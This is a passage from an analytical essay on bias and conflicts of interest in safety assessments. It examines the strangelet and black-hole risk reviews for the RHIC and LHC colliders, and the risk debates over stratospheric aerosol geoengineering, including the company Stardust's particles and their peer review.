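The fear about RHIC concerned strange matter, a hypothetical substance containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. (Quarks are the particles inside protons and neutrons.) Kent lists five conditions for it to destroy the Earth. First, strange matter would have to be stable. Second, small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to be able to carry a negative charge, because atomic nuclei would repel a positive lump. Third, the collider would have to make a negative strangelet. Fourth, the strangelet would have to survive while it slowed down in the surrounding matter. Fifth, it would have to absorb one nucleus after another until it had consumed the planet, leaving a dense ball about a hundred metres across. Kent says physicists generally find the arguments against the first three convincing,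 but that the last two would be plausible if those arguments were wrong.

Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, brought the possible danger of strangelets to public attention while trying to reassure people about RHIC. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* recounts how a reader named Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* in 1999 about the possibility that RHIC would create black holes. Wilczek replied that it couldn't, but added that it might produce strangelets, a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", though he didn't think a disaster was plausible.

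Black holes became the main worry about the LHC. If gravity behaves at tiny distances as it does at large ones, no collider now imaginable could squeeze enough energy into a small enough space to make one. But in some theories, space has extra dimensions too small for us to notice, and gravity seems weak because it leaks into them. If so, the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. People feared that one would settle inside the Earth and grow.

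### Collisions in nature

A new drug can be tested on a small group first, but a collider catastrophe would affect everyone, so physicists have looked for natural experiments instead. Cosmic rays are particles that travel through space at close to the speed of light, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. They have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. If collisions like these could produce something that destroys planets, we should expect to see the damage.

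Piet Hut and Martin Rees had applied this reasoning in 1983 to an even worse possibility, that a collision might tip empty space into a more stable state and destroy everything in the universe. They calculated that natural collisions were far more likely to have done this already than any collider was to do so in the foreseeable future.

The cosmic-ray argument depends on how closely natural collisions match those in a collider. A collider's two beams meet head on, so whatever they produce may be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, the products keep moving. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might therefore pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made at CERN could stay inside it.

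The nuclei also differ, because gold nuclei are rare in cosmic rays and the physicists who assessed RHIC therefore relied partly on collisions involving iron. A gold nucleus has 197 protons and neutrons, while an iron nucleus has 56. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) quotes the physicists' view that iron is "nearly as good" for the purpose. They also conceded that the Moon's survival would set no limit on the risk if one insisted on exactly RHIC's conditions and made the worst assumption about how fast the strangelets would move.

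Ord and colleagues describe another gap, which the cosmologist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005. Suppose natural collisions had destroyed 999 of every 1,000 planets like ours. People on the surviving planets would find their planet intact and might conclude that such disasters were rare. Since nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, the Earth's survival is poor evidence about how often planets are destroyed. The Moon's survival may be poor evidence too, because its runaway conversion to strange matter might release enough energy to kill everyone on Earth.

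Tegmark and Bostrom corrected a flaw in the original argument by using the date at which the Earth formed, and the conclusion still held. If natural catastrophes of this kind were common, observers would be more likely to live on a planet that formed earlier in the history of the universe. Because the Earth formed rather late, they concluded that such catastrophes strike a planet less than about once in a billion years. The limit for a collider is lower still, since a collider causes far fewer collisions than nature does.

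### "A comfortable margin of error"

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to examine the suggested disasters. They were Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Wilczek, whom the report lists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. In September 1999 they reported that theory "firmly excluded" a strangelet disaster, and they added bounds on the risk based on the survival of the Moon. In a separate paper, Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rujula and Ulrich Heinz, working at CERN, reasoned that strangelets made by cosmic rays colliding in space would drift into stars and make them explode, and that astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often.

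The table gives the bounds on the chance of a catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years of operation. The last column multiplies the most recent bound by a world population of 6 billion, as Kent did.

| Evidence | Bound in 1999 | Bound after revision | Expected deaths if the risk were as high as the latest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
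| The Moon, more cautious assumptions | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| The Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Exploding stars (main bound of Dar and colleagues) | 2 in 100 million | – | 120 |

The table's figures of 120 and 60,000 deaths are upper bounds on the expected toll from RHIC, not estimates of it. They show only how tightly the survival of the Moon and the stars limits the risk without relying on theoretical arguments for safety.

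On that question the 1999 report was badly wrong. It said that the two weaker bounds from the Moon, including the one of about 1 in 10,000, still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent replied that "no sane person" would try to reassure the public with such a figure, and suspected that the claim resulted from confusion. American regulators commonly reject a 1-in-10,000 risk of killing one person, according to Johnson. Newspapers missed the report's claim, which appeared in a technical passage that gave the number in a form few readers could interpret.

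Kent later suggested how four able physicists might have gone wrong. On their most cautious assumptions, the Moon had undergone about 10,000 times as many relevant collisions as RHIC would cause in ten years. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, collisions on the Moon should therefore have made about 10,000 of them. The Moon's chance of surviving would then be *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a decimal point followed by more than 4,000 zeros. This tiny probability rules out only a nearly certain disaster, though it could be mistaken for overwhelming evidence of safety. If the chance of disaster at RHIC is 1 in 10,000, collisions on the Moon should have made about one dangerous strangelet. The Moon's chance of surviving is then *e*⁻¹, or 37 per cent, so its survival would not be surprising. Excluding a risk with the customary 95 per cent confidence requires an expected number of about three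 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, so the bound should have been about 3 in 10,000.

Dar and colleagues made a related mistake when they wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound works out at one in 500 million a year. If the risk were that high, the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years would be about 63 per cent.

After Kent raised these points, the Brookhaven panel refined its calculations, which lowered its bounds tenfold. It also deleted the reassuring phrases and said that it would not try to decide how much risk was acceptable. The panel stressed that it found the theoretical arguments sufficient without the evidence from the Moon's survival. Kent thinks this position may be defensible, but it wasn't the case the panel had first put to the public.

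He accepts that the revision was an adequate scientific response, but he still objects to how RHIC was governed. As he understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly based on the original paper. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation based on the revision and made no effort to tell the press. In April 2003 its website still directed readers to the version with the errors. According to Johnson, nobody had made a new safety assessment as of 2016, although the laboratory had since run the machine beyond its planned ten years, increased its rate of collisions and added copper and uranium nuclei.

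### Were the Brookhaven reviewers biased?

The judge Richard Posner noted that every member of the panel either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted the results for his own theoretical work. In August 1999, before the panel had reported, MIT's student newspaper quoted Jaffe on the position of a laboratory director facing an "absurd safety question". Jaffe said Marburger had felt he must respond because ignoring the accusation would damage the laboratory's reputation. The physicists who assessed the risk at CERN also had an interest, because their laboratory was planning similar collisions and a scare about RHIC could easily have spread.

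Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist in Rome, took up the question in 2000. He thought the danger tiny but wrote, in a passage Johnson quotes, that the safety papers sometimes seemed "biased towards allaying fears". A lack of candour among colleagues and friends he had discussed the matter with privately also disturbed him. He felt that most of them worried more about how their words would affect the public than about presenting the facts objectively. Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, had a similar impression.

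The mistakes fit this suspicion. The comfortable margin and the 500 million years both made the evidence look more reassuring than it was. So did the Brookhaven panel's statement that the bound from exploding stars was 100 million times lower than safety required. In fact, a bound 100 million times higher would have allowed the Earth's destruction within five years. Uneven checking would produce this pattern, but three errors are very few, and they may all come from one misunderstanding about how bounds work.

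Kent made a mistake in the other direction, exaggerating the danger. His paper gave the panel's weakest bound as 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and Johnson repeated the wrong figure in his 2009 article. Johnson later tried to derive the figure, couldn't, and wrote to Kent, who published a correction in 2015. The error made no real difference to Kent's argument, but it went uncorrected for more than a decade in a paper whose readers had reason to welcome the larger number.

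Kent's main criticism was also, in some respects, a finding against interest. CERN helped pay for his work, which showed that physicists at CERN had misread their own bound. The two groups of reviewers also criticized each other's arguments. Dar and colleagues exposed an important problem in the argument from the Moon, and the Brookhaven panel's revised paper showed that the bound from exploding stars disappears under some assumptions. Kent gives the example of strangelets that last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. Those made at RHIC would have time to cause a disaster, but almost none of those made in space would survive long enough to reach a star.

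Posner also objected that the research benefits high-energy physicists and does little for anyone else. After weighing costs against benefits, he concluded that RHIC was probably not worth even a slight risk of global catastrophe. His conclusion depends on there being a slight risk. If theory rules the disaster out, as the panel believed, the value of the research matters to taxpayers but has no bearing on safety. Posner's argument works best against someone who relies on the bounds and admits they are not especially low.

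### Three arguments about black holes

In 1999 the Brookhaven panel dismissed the risk of black holes, arguing that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make them. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC, then under construction, could make black holes if extra dimensions exist and have suitable properties. One of those theorists was Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara.

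CERN set up a group to examine the problem. In 2003 the group accepted that the LHC might make black holes but said that they would evaporate almost at once. The claim about evaporation rested on Stephen Hawking's argument from the 1970s that black holes must give off radiation. Because energy and mass are equivalent, a black hole loses mass as it radiates, and smaller black holes lose it faster. Most physicists consider this theory secure, but nobody has observed the radiation. Then William Unruh, who had helped develop the theory, published work that called it into question.

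In 2007 CERN appointed another group, which based its case on a long paper by Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN. Giddings and Mangano asked what would happen if black holes didn't evaporate. Johnson explains that the answer depends on the number of dimensions. With eight or more, counting time, a black hole would need many billions of years to threaten the Earth. With five, it might consume the planet in about 300,000 years.

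For the cases of faster growth, Giddings and Mangano used white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars. Cosmic rays hitting a white dwarf would make any black holes that the LHC could, and some white dwarfs are dense enough to stop even fast-moving ones. A black hole that could consume the Earth would then have consumed the star. Astronomers can see very old white dwarfs of this kind, so either the black holes don't form or they do no harm. This answers the objection that black holes made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth.

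The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga replied in 2008 that the danger still couldn't be ruled out. Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of his points, and the public exchange with CERN ended there.

### Repair or a fixed conclusion?

Johnson sees a pattern in this history, with confident statements followed by unwelcome discoveries and then new defences. He says this could be evidence that the research was aimed at a predetermined result.

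However, each argument assumes less than the one before, as tends to happen in ordinary scientific correction. The 1999 argument assumed that gravity behaves the same way at tiny distances as at large ones. The 2003 argument allowed for extra dimensions but assumed that Hawking was right about black holes evaporating. The 2008 argument allowed for him being wrong as well. People determined to defend a conclusion might be expected to replace a failed assumption with an equally doubtful one.

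Johnson says that CERN stopped relying on evaporation, but the later arguments can also be read as additions to it. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for offering three layered arguments: black holes should evaporate, those that don't should mostly grow too slowly to matter, and the survival of dense stars rules out the rest. All three would have to fail before the Earth was in danger. This makes the case much less vulnerable to a single undetected flaw than the 1999 dismissal was, even though the arguments share some physics.

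Physicists in the field raised these problems themselves, which also counts in its favour. Unruh cast doubt on a theory he had helped to build. Giddings helped to show that the LHC might make black holes and later worked on whether they would be dangerous. Physicists would have been thrilled to see a microscopic black hole, so his first result was not unwelcome, but a community that was hiding the danger would hardly have published it.

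We can't tell how CERN would have behaved if the last argument had failed. It kept building the collider while the safety case was being revised. This created no risk of a black hole, because the machine wasn't running, but each year of construction increased the money that would be lost if the collider were found unsafe. Giddings and Mangano released their paper in 2008, the year CERN switched on the collider, which had cost billions. CERN doesn't seem to have said in advance what finding would have led it to wait.

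### The "foregone conclusion"

John Ellis, a CERN theorist who co-wrote the 2008 safety review, made the remark that critics quote most often. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) gives the context. Ellis said that whenever someone speculates about a new danger from accelerators, it is interesting to see why the danger isn't real, but "it always comes back to the cosmic-ray argument". Cartlidge, a journalist, asked if that made the safety reviews no more than a curiosity. "Correct," Ellis replied. "There is no scientific motivation for these reviews. They are a foregone conclusion". But he added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments were valid.

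In context, Ellis meant that the reviewers' conclusion was predictable because older evidence had already settled the matter, not because anyone had told them what to find. Yet he was slightly too confident about the evidence. The simple cosmic-ray argument, that the Earth has survived cosmic-ray collisions, does not cover black holes that would pass through the planet. Giddings and Mangano had to do a great deal of new work on white dwarfs to extend the argument to those black holes.

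The remark lowers the value of the review's verdict for readers who can't follow that work, since they could have predicted the verdict. The evidence from white dwarfs is no weaker, because anyone with the training can check whether those stars exist and whether they would stop a black hole, whatever Ellis expected.

### Who wrote the review

Johnson counts all five members of the 2008 review group as members of CERN's theory division. Cartlidge mentions one outsider, perhaps because the second version of the group's report removed one author's CERN affiliation. Mangano belonged to the group, which relied on his own paper. His coauthor, Giddings, worked in California, but while writing the paper he expected to take up a visiting position that CERN had already approved. The 2003 group was far more independent, with only one member from CERN. CERN relied more on its own staff for the 2008 review,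 when the argument had become harder for outsiders to follow.

Replacing the assessors with other particle physicists might not have reduced the conflict of interest much. About half the particle physicists in the world take part in CERN's research, and many of the others have friends who do. The physicist Sean Carroll wrote that a generation had risen from student to senior professor without a new phenomenon to discover or explain, and that the anticipation of the LHC was "close to unbearable".

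CERN's spokesman, James Gillies, defended the process when Cartlidge asked about it. The group's report went to CERN's scientific policy committee, whose members come from outside the laboratory, and a council representing the member states must approve CERN's operations. Giddings and Mangano posted their paper publicly, so anyone could comment, and it passed peer review at *Physical Review D*. These checks make it unlikely that an elementary mistake survived, but they protect less well against an error that the whole field would be inclined to make, because the reviewers came from the same field. Most of the critics worked in neighbouring subjects, such as quantum theory and astrophysics.

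The conclusion also became stronger each time it was repeated. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group, relying on their work, said that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". The policy committee then called the group's report a "proof" that the LHC was safe. The physics had not changed, and most of the public would have heard only the committee's statement.

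CERN's staff also avoided giving probabilities. Its chief scientist, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to say the probability of disaster was zero, rather than very small. In a talk at CERN in 2008, Ellis agreed with a colleague who praised him for not using the word "probability". He also described contacting Rees, who had said that the risk was no more than one in 50 million. According to Ellis, Rees gave him a statement saying that he had never made an estimate and didn't believe there was any risk.

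There was a decent reason for this caution, since physicists had seen people mistake Brookhaven's upper bound for an estimate and multiply it by the population of the world. Outsiders still publish figures that invite the same mistake. In 2016 two physicists with no apparent tie to CERN calculated that a much larger future collider would have less than a 16 per cent chance of trapping a stable black hole inside the Earth. A trapped black hole might be harmless, but few newspapers would explain that. Even so, when CERN says "zero" to avoid being misunderstood, readers can't tell whether it has a strong argument or only a firm policy on wording.

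### Lisa Randall on colliders and banks

Lisa Randall is an unusually good case for the cross-domain comparison, because she discussed both kinds of risk in one book. Randall is a Harvard physicist known for her theories of extra dimensions, which the LHC might have confirmed. She called the risk that the LHC would produce dangerous black holes "essentially nonexistent". She wrote that physicists didn't know the exact probability but didn't need to, because it was so small.

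She was much less relaxed about the financial crisis of 2008. Experts had considered too narrow a range of events, and she insisted that "even unlikely events need to be considered when they can have significant enough impact". She warned that predictions may be worthless if they leave out factors nobody has thought of, and that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest. Johnson objects that all of this also applies to particle physicists, who had wrongly said in 1999 that colliders couldn't make black holes and whose safety review came from people with ties to CERN.

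Randall could fairly reply that physical theory deserves more trust than financial models. Unlike traders, protons don't change their behaviour when someone publishes a theory about them. Physicists have tested much of the theory behind the LHC to many decimal places. Above all, cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions for billions of years, while the market in mortgage derivatives had existed for at most a few decades. Her two opinions are therefore consistent.

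The reply is stronger for the parts of the safety case based on white dwarfs and the long history of natural collisions than for those based on Hawking radiation, which nobody has seen, or the behaviour of black holes in extra dimensions, which may not exist. Randall admitted that physicists have no complete theory of such tiny black holes, though she didn't think this left a serious loophole. She also acknowledged that relying on experts had limits in the case of the LHC and that she didn't quite know how to address them. These admissions make it less likely that she was applying an easier standard to her own field. The comparison gives us a reason to ask her for an explanation, and she had a reasonable one for most of the safety case.

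### The lawsuits

Wagner, who had written to *Scientific American*, sued in California in May 1999 to stop RHIC. The court eventually dismissed the case because it had no jurisdiction over a laboratory in New York. He sued in New York in 2000, and the court there dismissed the case because he was still pursuing the one in California.

Opponents of the LHC also sued unsuccessfully in Switzerland, Germany and Hawaii and at the European Court of Human Rights. The Swiss case failed because treaties with Switzerland and France give CERN immunity from legal process. In Hawaii, where Wagner was one of two plaintiffs, the judge found that American money and participation didn't give the court jurisdiction under the environmental law the plaintiffs had invoked. By February 2010, according to Cartlidge, no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe.

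The dismissals do not show that a court examined CERN's case and found it sound, though an outsider who reads that judges repeatedly rejected the claims could easily think so. They are not evidence against CERN's case either.

Johnson thinks courts should hear such cases and examine the human side of the assessment, using the factors described earlier. Ellis said that Johnson's 2009 article read like "the prosecution in a Perry Mason trial". He also pointed out that Johnson was wrong to say the LHC would create particles that hadn't existed since the Big Bang, because cosmic rays create them all the time. This is a serious mistake, since the cosmic-ray argument for the LHC's safety depends on that fact. Don Lincoln, a physicist who worked on one of the LHC's experiments, feared that a project's fate might come to depend on "a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact".

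Lincoln's worry is reasonable, but persuasive speakers can also sway a dispute settled without judges, and the laboratory's press office is usually better funded than the plaintiffs.

### What years of safe running show

The LHC has produced collisions for well over a decade without catastrophe, since 2015 at close to its design energy. This record is weak evidence against a small risk, though it is strong evidence against almost certain disaster, which hardly anyone predicted. If the risk from RHIC had been as high as the worst figure in the 1999 report, the chance of ten safe years would still have been 99.99 per cent.

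Safe operation is even weaker evidence against some of the feared events. Critics suggested that a strangelet might take years or decades to begin a runaway reaction. Giddings and Mangano calculated that a stable black hole in a world with one extra dimension would take about 300,000 years to consume the Earth. If the LHC had made one in 2010, probably nobody would have noticed yet, so the reason for thinking it didn't is still the survival of white dwarfs.

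The experiments have provided more evidence than the mere absence of disaster. By 2010 RHIC had run for a decade without producing any strangelets. The LHC safety group argued that the LHC's heavy-ion collisions were even less likely to produce them, so RHIC's results supported the case that the LHC was safe. These results are a check on the theory of the kind that smaller, more frequent events can provide.

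Shortly after the LHC started in September 2008, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units, tore magnets from their floor bolts and released six tons of helium into the tunnel. CERN's first reports called this a "leak". Carroll, who was eager for the LHC's results, thought "explosion" was more accurate. The episode shows CERN choosing a mild word for bad news about its own machine, in a case where outsiders could later compare the word with the damage. It has no bearing on whether black holes evaporate.

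## Geoengineering

Refusing to cool the planet artificially carries a risk, because the planet would go on warming. An assessor who exaggerates the dangers of geoengineering could therefore do as much harm as one who understates them. By contrast, if CERN had never switched on its collider, physicists would have missed some discoveries, but the Earth would have been no less safe.

### How it would work and what could go wrong

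Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counteract global warming. In the most studied version, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, into the layer of air above the weather. Reflecting about 1 per cent of sunlight would cool the planet noticeably. The particles sink out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep releasing them to maintain the cooling. Most research concerns sulphate, tiny droplets of sulphuric acid like those that volcanoes produce.

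Sulphate absorbs some radiation, so it would warm the stratosphere while cooling the ground. Sandro Vattioni, who studies the risks and benefits of alternative particles at ETH Zurich, regards this as sulphate's main drawback. Vattioni (2026) explains in *Review of "Solid-particle stratospheric aerosol injection"* that the heating disturbs atmospheric circulation and rainfall. A weaker monsoon could threaten the food supply of hundreds of millions of people.

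The particles could also thin the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Two fairly harmless chlorine compounds can react on a particle's surface and release chlorine in a form that destroys ozone. Vattioni attributes a substantial part of the ozone change caused by sulphate to the heating rather than to this reaction.

The third large danger is that injection stops suddenly. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so if a war grounded the aircraft after decades of injection, the warming that the particles had masked would return. Raymond Pierrehumbert, a physicist at Oxford, warns in La Capital's *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global* of catastrophic warming within a few years. The severity would depend on how much warming the particles had masked and whether another country could restart the flights.

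### Errors in either direction

Suppose that injection would prevent 60 units of harm from warming this century. If its side effects would do 40 units of harm, going ahead would leave the world 20 units better off, but an alarmed assessor who estimates them at 70 might persuade governments to refuse. If the side effects would do 80 units of harm, going ahead would leave the world 20 units worse off, but a hopeful assessor who estimates them at 50 might persuade governments to proceed.

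Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could guard against their own optimism about the atomic bomb by overestimating the danger at uncertain steps in their calculation. With geoengineering, overestimating the side effects isn't a cautious choice, because it strengthens the case for leaving people exposed to more heat.

David Keith, a University of Chicago professor, advocates research on geoengineering. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he and his colleagues argue that the potential harm of not using geoengineering heavily outweighs the health risks of sulphate pollution. They are right to compare the risks of using it with those of not using it, but the comparison would also have to include changes in rainfall and ozone and the effects of a sudden stop. Another scientist told a New York panel in September 2026 that solar geoengineering had no "showstopper" risks, according to *Solar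 geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). Like "safe", "showstopper" describes both how large a risk is and whether it is worth taking.

### A patent on a balloon and hose

The best-known dispute over a conflict of interest in geoengineering concerned a test planned by Britain's SPICE project. The test would have pumped water, and only water, up a hose to a tethered balloon and sprayed it, to learn whether a much longer hose could one day carry particles to the stratosphere. Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, who led the project, cancelled the test in 2012.

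Physics World reported that before SPICE was proposed, the consultant Peter Davidson had applied for a patent on the kind of system it studied, together with Hugh Hunt and Chris Burgoyne of Cambridge. Davidson had advised the workshop where SPICE began, and Hunt became an investigator on the project. According to *A charter for geoengineering*, Watson called the patent application "a potentially significant conflict of interest" and a decisive factor in the cancellation. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* gives his other reason, that no international agreement governed such research.

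Nobody accused the applicants of wrongdoing. The Conversation reported that they wanted to protect their intellectual property rather than make money, and that the funders knew about the application before they awarded the £1.6 million grant. But some of the team learned the details only a year into the project. Tim Kruger of Oxford, another adviser at the workshop, said in Scientific American's *Canceled* that he had known Davidson was exploring commercial opportunities, but not that Davidson had applied for a patent.

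The patent gave nobody a reason to misjudge the danger of spraying water, but it could have influenced a later comparison of hoses with aircraft, for which other people would have relied on the project's results. Davidson's role as adviser raised a separate question, because the workshop could favour projects that used his invention, though no evidence suggests that he steered it. Telling the funders about the patent also did not inform colleagues who had to decide whether to put their names to the work.

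Keith had argued that governments should ban patents on ways of reflecting sunlight, and Wilsdon recalls the Oxford Principles, which treat geoengineering as a public good. Keith has had a commercial interest in a different technology, as the founder of a company that captures carbon dioxide from the air. The oil company Occidental bought it in 2023. Carbon capture both complements sunlight-reflecting aerosols and competes with them for money, so it is hard to say which way this interest would bias his judgement.

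### Who gains if it looks safe

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company that three physicists founded in 2023, has the largest commercial stake in geoengineering. It has raised $75 million, with the venture firm Lowercarbon Capital leading the latest round, and hopes to sell its solar geoengineering system to governments, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). The plan would cost about $10 billion a year, Paddison reports in *This company says it can help cool the planet*. Stardust will earn very little unless governments decide its particles are safe enough to release.

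Meyer (2025) reports that the geoengineering startup Stardust wants to patent its particle. In *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet*, Temple quotes the climate economist Gernot Wagner, who thinks pressure from investors could "drive the timelines". *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months* (Hiar and Mathiesen 2025) revealed that Stardust had hired lobbyists. The lobbying firm responded that it had failed to disclose the work because of a clerical error.

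Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, says the company won't deploy anything until governments authorise it. He told the Independent that it would be "irresponsible" not to prepare the option now (Marcus, *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*). Waiting for permission addresses the fear of a rogue release, but the worry about bias remains because governments would rely partly on the company's evidence when deciding whether to give permission.

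Backers of geoengineering who own no shares in it can still have reasons to favor it. In October 2026 a nonprofit, Renaissance Philanthropy, gathered more than 250 people in Reykjavik to discuss intervening in the climate. Its chief scientist, Joshua Elliott, told Heatmap that "we are screwed" under the existing approach to climate change (*Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). Someone who expects disaster without a remedy has a reason to find the remedy tolerable, even if, as may be true here, the expectation is right. Governments may also have strategic motives. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue these technologies and assess their risks with the aim of gaining an advantage.

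### Who gains if it looks dangerous

Hundreds of researchers have signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding for solar geoengineering research. Supporters of the agreement argue that nobody could govern the technology fairly and that studying it makes its use more likely. A signatory who later found the risks modest would have to contradict a public position she shares with many colleagues.

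The Center for International Environmental Law employs a geoengineering campaign manager, Mary Church, who calls the technology "inherently unpredictable". Her post might not exist if the organisation thought the danger was small. University scientists could lose influence over their field to a company with far more money. Keith and Visioni have publicly opposed for-profit development and disputed some companies' technical claims. They present their objections as the concerns of people who have worked on the science for decades, and Keith supports research, so general hostility to the technology is an unlikely explanation. Stardust's conflict looks more severe because none of these critics stands to earn billions if governments reject the technology.

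When Stardust disclosed its particles in May 2026, the website SRM360 collected reactions in *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*. Perhaps surprisingly, two climate campaigners, Quentin Scott of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network and Craig Segall of Climate Hub, wanted more public research on geoengineering, under public control.

### A substitute for cutting emissions?

Jessica Wan, a climate scientist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, told O'Callaghan (*'It's extremely controversial'*, 2026) that people have typically seen geoengineering as a way to deter efforts to cut emissions. An oil producer, or a government that wanted to postpone those cuts, would welcome a finding that injection was cheap and safe.

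Developers and funders reject this aim. One of the Stardust papers collected in *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials it wants to sprinkle* (Geoengineering News, 2026) describes injection as an interim measure while emissions fall, and calls deployment "premature". ARIA, a British government agency, funds research on climate cooling. In its *Exploring Climate Cooling*, programme director Mark Symes calls decarbonisation "the only sustainable route" out of the climate crisis.

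Stardust would probably sell its system for longer if emissions fell slowly, so rapid cuts are against its commercial interest, but saying that it supports them doesn't reduce its sales. Opponents of injection can be biased too. A scientist who fears that good news about injection will weaken the will to cut emissions has a reason to emphasise the bad news.

### Stardust's particles under review

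Before Stardust revealed what its particles were made of, it told DW that they were "chemically inert in the stratosphere, and safe for humans and ecosystems". Yedvab said that sulphate was not a safe or responsible option. In May 2026 the company released seven papers describing two particle designs. The first is a sphere of amorphous silica, a common food additive, and the second is a calcium carbonate core inside a silica shell.

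The papers show why the company wants the second design. In its laboratory measurements, calcite, a form of calcium carbonate, held about 10,000 times as much hydrogen chloride as amorphous silica, which suggests that bare calcite would damage ozone more. But in the company's model, calcite heats the stratosphere only about a tenth as much as silica. A calcite core in a silica shell might combine the advantages of both if the shell survives.

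Outsiders had already written that the effect of silica-based materials on ozone "remains largely unknown" (Lima, Al-Kuwari and Gladich, 2025, *Before We Inject*).

One of the seven papers, *Solid-particle stratospheric aerosol injection* (Lederer, Wygoda and colleagues, 2026), then went through open peer review, in which the journal posts the referees' comments. The paper models how the cooling depends on the material and on where and when aircraft release it. Three of its four authors worked for Stardust and the fourth was advising it, and they declared these ties.

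The referees disagreed. Ben Kravitz began by admitting that he did "not think highly of Stardust", and recommended rejection. Vattioni advised the journal not to publish. He had told SRM360 in May that a for-profit company with competing interests should not lead such research. A third, anonymous referee rated the paper's scientific merit as high and asked for minor revisions.

The recommendations alone might suggest that the first two referees were punishing the company, and Kravitz did overstate one danger. He warned that breathing silica is deadly, citing the lung disease silicosis. Lederer, Wygoda and colleagues (2026) replied in *Response to Referee 1* that crystalline silica causes silicosis, whereas theirs is amorphous. Vattioni also rejected the silicosis point, and his view is more credible because he was not sympathetic to the company. His reasoning was weaker than theirs, though.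 He said that the more than 50 million tonnes of sand that blow off the Sahara each year are orders of magnitude more than injection would involve, but Stardust's manufacturing study looks ahead to 10 million tonnes of particles a year, about a fifth as much.

All three referees also said that the paper neglected earlier research. Kravitz and the anonymous referee objected to the claim that its results closely matched those of an older model. Pairs of particles that had stuck together made up 20 to 25 per cent of the mass in the older model, but 5 to 10 per cent in the new one. Because a favourable referee also raised this objection, hostility can't explain it. The overstatement made the company's model look better.

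Lederer and colleagues agreed to remove the term "bio-compatibility", conceding that it was overstated for a paper that didn't analyse where the particles would land or who would breathe them. They also agreed to state, as an assumption still to be verified, that stratospheric chemistry wouldn't significantly change how the particles interact with light. In August they submitted a revised manuscript with a restructured introduction, according to their *Response to Referee 2*. The review therefore corrected a claim much like one Stardust had made publicly. It couldn't establish that the particles are safe, because the model contains no chemistry.

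Ali Akherati, who studies aerosols at the research organisation Reflective, told SRM360 that Stardust had made its chemical measurements at room temperature. But the summary of one of the seven papers describes low-temperature measurements. His other objection seems stronger. He said that sulphuric acid already in the stratosphere would condense on the particles and give them a surface like sulphate's, with the same problems.

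Keith praised the company's work on coatings but saw no reason to think its particles less risky than sulphate, and thought the unknown risks would certainly be larger. This conclusion is convenient for him, because he has argued for years that sulphate's risks are worth studying. But Vattioni, who specialises in solid particles, also says that they involve greater uncertainties than sulphate. Given his specialism, that is closer to a finding against his own interest, and it is probably the best reason to doubt Yedvab's ranking of the two.

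Vattioni also asked whether any company could submit its research and "get free expert reviews of their business case". The complaint is understandable, since a published paper would help Stardust win customers. Independent scientists could avoid helping the company by refusing to review its work, but this might make the safety assessment worse, because nobody outside Stardust would find the mistakes. Vattioni suspects that experts have declined to collaborate with Stardust because of its practices, and he blames the papers' errors on the authors' lack of expertise.

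Stardust has also proposed standards for judging such work, in a 14-page document that Hiar (2026) describes in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*. Daniele Visioni of Cornell objects to a contest between particles in which the company with most to gain sets the rules. In a statement to SRM360, Yedvab invited suggestions for improving the principles and promised to open the company's work to independent validation. In December 2026, Kushnir and three co-authors, including Stardust's co-founder Amyad Spector, argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles can help build the measurement tools that any decision would need. That may be true, but a government that adopted those tools might come to favour the kind of particle Stardust sells.

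### Rules on conflicts of interest

The American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, has published an ethical framework for research on climate intervention. Visioni, who helped write it, says the framework requires full clarity about funding, aims and plans, partly so that nobody can hide negative results. Vattioni thinks Stardust's practices don't meet its standards, but the society can't force the company to comply.

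The US National Academies recommended in 2021 that a public research programme have a code of conduct, a public register of experiments and "exit ramps", meaning conditions for ending research that proves too risky. These conditions would provide a way to stop the research, as long as someone without a stake in it decided when they were met.

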